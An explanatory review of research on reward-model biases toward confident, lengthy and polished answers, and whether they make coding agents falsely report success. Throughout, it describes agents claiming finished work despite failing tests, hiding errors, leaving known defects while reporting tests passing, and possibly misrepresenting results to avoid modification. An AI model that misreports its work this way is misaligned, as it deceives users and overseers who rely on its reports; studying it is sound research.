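# Reward-model bias toward confident, positive and complete-sounding answers, and the self-favoring errors it can cause without strategy

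## What is a self-favoring error, and why might a reward model cause one?

A self-favoring error is a false statement by a language model that makes the model's own work or ability look better than it is. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, to add a password-reset feature to a website. The agent writes the code and runs the project's twelve tests. Three fail, and the failures are recorded in its log. The agent then stops work and tells the developer that the feature is finished and working.

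A biased reward model could explain the agent's false report about the password reset without assuming that the agent lied. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. If the reward model scores answers too highly for sounding confident, positive and complete, training will push the language model toward sounding that way whether or not the work succeeded. Most of the language model's errors will then make its work look better than it was, without any aim to deceive. For this explanation to hold, three things have to be true: reward models have the bias, training passes it on, and the bias causes false reports in actual use. Even conclusive evidence that reward models have the bias would not show that it causes those reports.

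Similar cases turn up in real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded. In one, the agent added calls to set up some missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, and the agent then found that its routine discarded every database command. The agent had done real work and may not have known that it was useless. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, includes a case that looks less innocent, from a task designed to induce deception. The agent identified a defect, left it in place, and reported "All tests passing," which was true of the visible tests.

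### How preference training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request, and train the reward model to predict those picks. Last, they train the model from the first step to write answers that the reward model scores highly. At this stage the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers.

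The usual way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to both changes nothing.

Suppose 100 people compare two reports on the failed password feature. In report A, the agent claims that the feature is finished and working. In report B, it admits that three tests fail and that it has not found the cause. The people see only the two reports, and 69 of them pick A. A score gap of ln(69/31), or about 0.8, reproduces this split, so the reward model might end up giving A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 1.0. Training leads to this gap because it penalizes the reward model, for each pick, by minus the logarithm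 of the probability the model gave to that pick. At a gap of 0.8, the penalty is 0.37 when a person picks A and 1.17 when a person picks B, and any other gap gives a higher average penalty over the 100 picks. The formula does not include whether a report is true, so truth can affect the scores only through people's picks, and these people had no way to check the reports.

A reward model also has to score answers that no person has compared, so it generalizes from features of the text. Confident reports probably accompany good work more often than bad, so confidence is a useful cue, but it can be exploited. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that all five reward models tested favored a wrong answer stated directly over the same answer stated with uncertainty.

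In the last step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes answers that score above average more likely and the rest less likely. A small score gap in A's favor therefore makes reports like A more common, though how much more depends on how training is done.

Part of the problem is that the person sees so little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs graphics drivers and can send error messages to a place where the user never looks. When no error appears, the user cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure. If the user interprets the silence optimistically, the run with the hidden error wins the comparison, and the assistant learns to hide errors. In the paper's definitions, G is the true value of a run and G_obs is the value a person expects from what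 they observed. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). The paper's model assumes that what the person observes depends only on the state of the computer, and it leaves out the case where the AI tells the person how things went. The password-reset report is that case, and it is if anything easier for the agent, which only has to write a sentence.

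### Reward models, LLM judges and programmatic checks

A grader is whatever scores an answer, and whether a false report can earn a higher score depends on the kind of grader. A reward model outputs a number that it learned to produce from comparisons. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade, and it can also give reasons. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, which includes instructions to be objective and to ignore the length of the answers. Whether a judge follows those instructions has to be tested. A programmatic check is a piece of code, such as the test suite itself. On the password feature, it returns three failures and doesn't use the final report, so reports A and B get the same score.

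The test suite rewards neither the false claim nor the honest admission, so training on it alone leaves the wording of the report unsupervised. If developers then add a reward model or an LLM judge that reads the report, that grader's preferences will be the main influence on the wording. A bias in an LLM judge would do the same damage as a bias in a reward model, so the hypothesis applies to any grader that reads prose and cannot, or does not, check it.

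### Overclaims, underclaims and direction

An agent overclaims when it reports achieving more than the record supports, and underclaims when it reports achieving less. The record is the log of commands, outputs and edits. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work, so an agent can overclaim even when its code is fine. The password-reset report is a false success claim, the plainest kind of overclaim, in which the agent says it completed a task or step when it did not.

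Many false reports are not self-favoring, or not clearly so. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection added four to-do files to six existing ones and reported a total of fourteen, an error that did not make its work look better. A case in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, is harder to classify. A model reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own development record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. Taken alone, this error makes the work look worse. But the same report left out four regressions that the model had recorded for the version it delivered, and a task reported as always scoring zero would not look like a regression. To call an error self-favoring, an observer has to decide what the model's apparent interest is, meaning the outcome that would seem to benefit it, such as a high score, but does not have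 to assume that the model wants anything.

The direction of errors matters because honest mistakes have no obvious reason to favor the person who makes them. Someone who misreads test logs at random should sometimes report a failure that did not happen, whereas a liar's errors should favor the liar. Economists use this logic to detect lying that they cannot observe. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had participants roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Nobody can prove that a single report is a lie, but the distribution of fair rolls is known, so a surplus of high-paying numbers across the group shows that some participants lied.

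With a die, only the reporter could bias the results, but in most settings there are other possible causes. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used software to recompute about 250,000 published p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. Of the results reported as statistically significant, 1.56% came out nonsignificant, while 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant came out significant. The errors tend to favor the result researchers usually want, and Nuijten and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Authors may round down on purpose, or they may fail to double-check results they welcome. They may also err equally often in both directions, with journals publishing mainly the errors that came out significant. This last explanation is the closest human analogue of a trained reporting bias,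 because a selection process can keep mainly the errors in one direction without any author intending it.

### Comparing the right two rates

The fair comparison is between how often an agent falsely claims success in failed runs and how often it falsely claims failure in successful runs. Counting the errors in each direction is not enough, because an agent that fails often has more chances to falsely claim success. Here are two invented agents with 1,000 runs each.

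| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 800 | 200 |
| False success claims | 40 | 40 |
| False success rate | 5% | 20% |
| Successful runs | 200 | 800 |
| False failure claims | 10 | 40 |
| False failure rate | 5% | 5% |

Suppose Agent A misreports 5% of its failures and 5% of its successes. It has no bias, but it makes four times as many errors in its own favor as against itself because it fails four times as often as it succeeds. Agent B is biased even though it makes 40 errors in each direction, because its misreporting rate is four times as high for failures as for successes.

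Published figures rarely fit this table. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claim completion, and the record contradicts none of the 21 reports that admit partial completion or failure. Both figures group reports by what the agent claimed, not by whether the build succeeded. If few builds succeeded, the agent had little opportunity to report failure falsely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives half of the comparison by starting from failed runs. Of 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 616 (35.6%) ended with the agent claiming success and 753 with an honest admission, while the rest were ambiguous. The comparison also needs the share of the 8,146 successful runs that ended with a report of failure.

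The choice of denominator can change the answer a great deal. Nuijten and colleagues' percentages also start from what authors reported, but their journal-by-journal counts allow a calculation that starts from the recomputed results. About 5.6% of the results that recompute as nonsignificant appeared in print as significant, while roughly 0.3% of those that recompute as significant appeared as nonsignificant. The ratio rises from 1.6 to more than 20 because significant results outnumber nonsignificant ones nearly four to one in print. The larger ratio is not obviously better, because it treats the recomputed value as the truth, and a misplaced decimal point in a test statistic can make a correct p-value look false. Similarly, an agent's correct report can look false if the tests that define success are broken.

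Even the correct pair of rates can differ for innocent reasons. Advani found two agent designs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, that always write "success" when they finish, so every error in those reports is a false claim of success. An agent can also make one-sided errors by trusting its own tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. An agent that took its own passing tests as proof of success would be wrong about nearly half of those stages, always in its own favor. It would make the opposite error only if it stopped while its tests were failing on correct code, which an agent that keeps working until its tests pass will rarely do. Smyth and colleagues avoid much of this problem by checking claims against the agent's own record,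 which in the password-reset case included the three failures.

### Four explanations for the false report

The password-reset report could have come about in at least four ways.

- Unbiased mistakes: the agent overlooked or misread the three failures, and it would have been just as likely to misread passes as failures.
- A trained reporting bias: training reinforced favorable reports, so the agent tends to write them, with no aim behind the tendency and regardless of what it believes about its grader.
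- Reward-seeking: the agent believes that its grader rewards claims of completion, and it would have admitted the failures had it believed that the grader rewards candor.
- Deliberate misrepresentation for a further end: the agent represents the claim as false and makes it because of what the developer will then believe, in order to secure something else, such as avoiding modification.

If a model makes errors in its apparent interest much more often than errors against it, that is evidence that its mistakes are biased. The difference does little to show whether the cause is a trained reporting bias, reward-seeking or deliberate misrepresentation, since all three would lead to the same pattern.

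In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can reliably take actions that earn reward without representing reward at all. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior, and this report follows them in separating reward-seeking from trained bias. Their definition covers a model that treats approval as an end in itself or pursues it to protect some other objective. Reward-seeking can therefore overlap with deliberate misrepresentation. Whether a trained bias might count as deception depends on the definition of deception.

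One model may also contain a mixture. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mostly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes agents that skip the harder parts of large tasks and then claim to have finished. The essay's guess is that the cause is a jumble of drives and heuristics instilled by poor grading of hard-to-check work, rather than coherent misaligned goals. This is an informed impression from heavy use, not an experimental result. The essay also reports that when the user asks directly whether the agent completed the full instructions, it typically admits at once that it did not. An agent trying to deceive the user would presumably have kept claiming it had finished, so the quick admission fits a habit attached to writing final reports. But it also suggests that the agent may have had the information it needed to write a true report.

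## Do reward models prefer confident answers to hedged ones?

On factual questions, reward models prefer confident answers to hedged ones, often strongly enough to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one. A hedge is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure". The best tests, from 2026, add a hedge to an answer and change nothing else. Studies from 2023 to 2025 mostly made less controlled comparisons, and many used models that are now old, but they give some idea of where the preference comes from.

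### Early evidence from people and reward models

People notice fewer errors in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers marked a sample themselves as a check. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, especially in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts, which were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this is weaker evidence because good answers may strike people as more assertive.

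Annotators seem to dislike expressions of doubt more than they like expressions of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for hedges and for expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%. Annotators favored plain statements with neither, but readers take those as confident too. In a trivia game in the same study, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty.

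A reward model trained on those datasets favored plain phrasing over hedged phrasing far more strongly. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each paired with only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", and no city. Plain openers scored 4.03 on average, openers expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged openers −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openers corresponds to a predicted preference of more than 99% for the plain ones, whereas the annotators had only a slight preference. The comparison is rough, because the annotators judged whole answers and the reward model scored fragments. The fragments also contained no answers, so the test could not measure whether the penalty for hedging would outweigh the reward for being right.

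People's preference for confident answers also depends on the setting. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) identified recurring differences between paired answers in seven datasets and estimated how each affected an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points. But in PRISM, where annotators were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects, asserting a definitive opinion lowered it by 8 points. The study excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so these figures are about advice and opinion.

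Human raters may lose this bias entirely when they can check the answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that hedges and expressions of certainty swayed LLM judges but not human raters who had a reference answer. The human sample had only 100 items, but the result makes sense because a rater who knows the right answer doesn't need the writer's tone as a clue.

### The same answer with different confidence scores

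Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came closer to isolating confidence. They started from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labeled better, and appended a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores were from 0 to 3. There were four conditions:

- Answers only: the original pair, with no confidence scores.
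- Confidence reversed: the better answer with a low score against the worse answer with a high one.
- Better answer twice: identical copies of the better answer, one with a high score and one with a low score.
- Worse answer twice: identical copies of the worse answer, again with a high and a low score.

The main results cover a conventional reward model and a language model trained directly on preference comparisons, which can also serve as a reward model. Both usually picked the better answer when there were no confidence scores. They picked the worse answer much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one. When the two answers were identical except for their scores, both models favored the copy with the high score, whether the copied answer was the better or the worse of the original pair.

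It is reasonable for a reward model to favor high confidence in a better answer. The most informative condition compares two copies of the worse answer that differ only in their confidence scores. The content can't explain the model's choice, and a good grader should prefer the copy with the low score. This test is weakened by the fact that "worse" in RewardBench doesn't always mean false.

### Training with corrected scores

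Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections while training language models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for the last step of preference training. The correction called PPO-M retrains the reward model before it is used. For a better answer $y_c$ and a worse answer $y_r$, it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,\text{high})-R(y_c,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,\text{low})-R(y_r,\text{high})\big)$$

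where R is the score and σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a score gap into a probability. The loss falls when the reward model scores high confidence above low on better answers and low above high on worse ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer to get $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

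$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

If the running average is 1.0 and an answer scores 0.6, stating 90% confidence cuts the reward to 0.28, while stating 20% raises it to 0.84. These effects are reversed for an answer that scores above average.

The table gives results for Llama3-8B, an open model, on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, calculated from the published figures. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident throughout; otherwise it is an upper limit on that average.

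| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 20.8% | 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3% | 94% |
| Ordinary reward model, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2% | 100% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1% | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6% | 82% |

In Leng and colleagues' tests of Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO reduced calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons across six datasets and two ways of prompting, and accuracy rose in all nine. These figures mostly don't support the paper's description of ordinary PPO as harming calibration. Calibration clearly worsened on CommonsenseQA when some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score and the uncorrected reward model graded the reply. After that training, the model gave nearly full confidence scores for everything.

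Both corrections lowered confidence with little loss of accuracy, but they did not make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on this dataset. On a measure of that ability where 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.59 before preference training, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C. Both methods also rely on some other signal of quality. PPO-C uses the reward model's score for the bare answer, so if a reward model overrated the false password-reset report, PPO-C would reward the agent for sounding surer of it.

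### Hedged and direct answers at fixed correctness

Fein and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took about 27,000 questions from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer in two ways: "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". With a correct answer C, an incorrect answer I, and U for added uncertainty, a reward model that is competent at the task should score them in this order:

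$$r(C)\ge r(C+U)\ge r(I+U)\ge r(I)$$

A correct answer should beat an incorrect one whatever the wording. Directness should help a correct answer and hurt an incorrect one.

Three of the five reward models were from the Skywork family, one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was the older DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. All but DeBERTa were at or near the state of the art. The first two columns of figures below are from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, and the last is the average across all four benchmarks.

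| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 points |
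| Ideal | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Every model usually scored direct wrong answers above hedged right ones on every benchmark, except for AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged right answer higher 62.6% of the time. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time, yet on multiple-choice school mathematics it scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

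Stronger reward models also show the bias. DeBERTa lost the least accuracy, partly because it was already near chance on these tasks. The test used only one hedge, which adds seven words, so the size of the penalty could vary with the phrasing, and a little of it might come from the added length.

### Isn't confidence a fair sign of quality?

A preference for confident answers is partly justified. People who know the answer tend to say it plainly, and a correct answer is more useful without needless doubt, so the ideal ranking puts the direct correct answer first. A language model's hedging is also some evidence that its answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a grader that relies on tone will miss most errors.

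The objection has some merit when the two answers differ. A grader that can't tell which answer is right may reasonably mark down the hedged one, which could justify part of the 22.6-point loss. But the objection doesn't justify preferring the confident version of the same wrong answer, because both versions are equally wrong and the hedged one is less misleading.

A reward model may fail to detect that an answer is wrong, but its preference should still depend on how likely the answer is to be right. It should prefer direct wording on questions it can judge well, and hedged wording more often on questions it gets wrong. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference hardly changed between the two kinds of question. On MMLU questions where it ranked the right answer first, it preferred the direct version of that answer to the hedged version 99.7% of the time. On questions where it ranked the answers wrongly,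 the figure was still 98.6%. AllenAI-Llama-8B did better on PlausibleQA, where the figure dropped from 84.6% on questions it ranked correctly to 23.5% on those it ranked wrongly.

This doesn't mean that graders should reward hedging for its own sake. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, penalizes excessive hedging because a model could otherwise game its judge by qualifying everything. Each hedge beyond a free allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it to about 61% of its original value. The allowance grows with the length of the caption, so the model can still express ordinary doubt without a penalty.

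Where answers can be checked, developers can make the reward for confidence depend on being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correctness with the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q the stated confidence, and a the weight on correctness:

$$\text{reward}=a\,y-(q-y)^2$$

For an answer with probability p of being right, the best policy is to state a confidence of q = p, which earns ap − p(1 − p) on average. With a = 1 this equals p², so answers that are more likely to be right always earn more on average. With a = 0.5, however, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.06 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found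 that models can learn such exploits, and gives conditions on the reward that rule them out. These methods need a known right answer during training, so they help least where a grader has only the agent's account of its work.

### Removing the hedge from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last step converts these into a score. The researchers recorded the final activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction p that represents hedging. For an answer with activations h, the correction is

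$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The term $p^{\top}h$ measures how far the activations lie along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. If the last step is a weighted sum with weights w, the removal changes the score by $-\alpha(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$. Two answers that differ only along the hedging direction therefore get the same score at α = 1, while half the gap between their scores remains at α = 0.5.

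At full strength, the correction almost eliminated the accuracy lost to hedging, leaving effects that ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the hedged wrong answer on MMLU 47.1% of the time, up from 2.4%. This is close to indifference and well short of the ideal 100%, but the model's preference for direct answers now depended more on whether it had ranked the question correctly. It favored the direct version of a right answer 65.4% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% of the time on the others.

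The same technique had mixed results on explicit confidence labels. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers, noted which label the reward model scored highest, and correlated that label with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. A higher correlation means better calibration, with high-confidence labels scoring highest mainly on questions the model gets right. Full-strength removal raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 0.068 to 0.146 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. But it lowered the correlation for both Llama-based models, from 0.271 to 0.102 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa's correlation stayed near zero throughout.

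This is probably because the direction contains both an unwarranted bias toward confidence and useful information about when confidence is deserved. The two Llama-based models had the best calibration to begin with, so they had the most room to get worse. At half strength, AllenAI-Llama-8B improved to 0.332 and Skywork-Llama-8B was essentially unchanged at 0.353. Developers would therefore have to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

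Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so their correction could still fail in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proved that scores on a fixed test set cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. As an example, they trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B with a length penalty. Answers became shorter, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words.

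In the same experiment, training without the length penalty left the language model's stated confidence where it had started, even though Skywork-Llama-8B has one of the largest biases against hedging. This suggests that a biased reward model doesn't always make the policy more confident. In the CommonsenseQA results above, ordinary PPO also barely changed implied confidence, but confidence rose sharply when training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model graded it. Perhaps the bias has most effect when the policy regularly makes statements about its own reliability during training, as agents would if they ended each run with a report to a grader. This is an inference from two small sets of experiments. Asking for scores may not be necessary, since Leng and colleagues also found a clear shift toward high confidence when they compared public models before and after preference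 training.

### From answers to reports about work

All these tests score answers to questions or general chat responses, rather than an agent's reports on its own work. Fein and colleagues also note that most of their study is limited to tasks with verifiable answers. A reward model might treat "I'm not entirely sure the capital is Port Vila" differently from "I'm not entirely sure the fix works", since the doubt in the second sentence shows the user what to check.

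An honest report of failure also doesn't need a hedge. "Three tests fail" is as direct as "all tests pass", so a bias against uncertain wording alone would give the password-reset agent no reason to hide the failures. The bias fits better with cases where the agent has not checked its work, such as when an agent assured a user that missing database tables would now exist. An accurate report would have needed a hedge there, and leaving it out would probably have scored better. The bias could explain a claim that contradicts the agent's own log only if the grader also favored good news over bad.

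## Do reward models prefer longer, more polished and more positive answers?

Reward models often prefer polished answers, but they no longer consistently prefer long ones. There is little evidence that they prefer good news, the preference that matters most for the password-reset report, which turned bad news into good. Developers also can't safely fix these biases one at a time, because correcting one can strengthen another.

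### Length bias in 2023

Early preference training made answers much longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers as a stand-in for preferences, and RLCD has dialogues with automatically generated preferences. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Higher reward at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

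They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured nothing but length. For an answer y and a target length L, the reward was

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

which peaks at 1 when the answer hits the target. Models trained on this formula beat the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Models trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

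This result doesn't show that reward models measured only length. The judges in these comparisons were prompted language models, which may favor long answers themselves. Length alone also can't explain the wins on WebGPT. The length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens there, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a training penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

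Reward models learn the bias from their training data. On WebGPT, the correlation between answer length and score was 0.72. When researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Even a modest imbalance can make length a useful shortcut. A model that always picked the longer answer would match people's preferences in 58% of test pairs in the Anthropic data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

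### Newer reward models can penalize length

By 2026, several leading reward models had the opposite bias, against long answers, at least on school mathematics. Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer of about 171 words, and with the same right answer padded to about 477. A reward model with no length bias would pick the right answer equally often in either version. The older DeBERTa model was near chance at ordinary lengths but picked the right answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, so a concise wrong answer could beat a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and apparently overcorrected. A reward model can reasonably mark down a right answer for padding, but it should still rank that answer above a wrong one.

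Results differ for more general requests. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with pairs of answers where people had preferred one. For each trait, a language model rewrote the worse answer to add the trait and the better answer to remove it. A second language model then checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers discarded any where it no longer agreed with the original human preference. The table gives the percentage of each reward model's correct choices that became wrong after rewriting.

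| Reward model | Length | Formatting | Specific detail | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, older version | 22.2% | 46.8% | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 38.2% | 35.2% | 18.9% | 8.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, base version | 31.8% | 38.4% | 38.2% | 9.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, Tulu version | 30.8% | 40.4% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
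| GRM-Llama-8B | 21.4% | 50.2% | 26.8% | 12.4% |

Three of the four newer models that Fein and colleagues tested are in this table: Skywork-Qwen-8B, Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B. They still lost between 12.5% and 38.2% of their correct choices when the worse answer was lengthened and the better one shortened. The kind of request may explain the difference, since extra words rarely improve a worked solution to a school problem but often add something useful to general advice.

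These percentages overstate the bias in the most robust models, because rewriting also corrected some of their mistakes. Across the nine traits the study tested on reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B changed 288 choices from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to about 81.5%. Many of these choices were probably so close that any rewording could have changed them.

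The effect of length can also vary within one reward model. In the models that Zhao and colleagues trained, scores rose steeply with length among short answers, leveled off among longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones. Such a model could favor a fuller answer over a terse one and still penalize padding.

A length correction can also appear to work when requests are pooled but reverse the bias within individual requests. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction on five reward models using AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Across all requests together, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same request, and within requests the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the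 original one. On school mathematics, all five models still tended to score longer answers higher after the same correction.

The general claim that reward models prefer long answers is therefore no longer safe. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, an October 2026 study of automated judges, still repeats it, citing work by Singhal and colleagues from three years earlier. The claim fits many older models, but developers using a current one need to measure the effect on the kind of text they plan to grade.

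### Structure, jargon and vagueness

Reward models agree with people about some aspects of polish much more than others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each trait, a language model answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the trait, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original would have mixed the trait's effect with other changes that rewriting makes, such as smoother phrasing.

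The reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose answers 60.1% of the time. To check whether these preferences were mistaken, the researchers took the majority of three human judgments on each pair. People preferred structured answers about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The 89.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the reward models, though people may also overrate lists.

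The reward models failed more clearly on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The vagueness test used research questions about language processing, which call for specific answers, and compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that made many broad ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

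A preference for vagueness could matter for agents. An agent with three failing tests could report "I improved the reset flow and addressed several reliability issues" without saying anything clearly false. A grader that favors broad claims might score that report above a precise account of what still fails. But this only extrapolates from research questions, and the results on specific detail in the table above point partly the other way. Reward models also chose wrongly when details such as numbers and technical terms were added to the worse answer and removed from the better one. Perhaps many broad claims and a few precise-looking details both make an answer seem to cover more.

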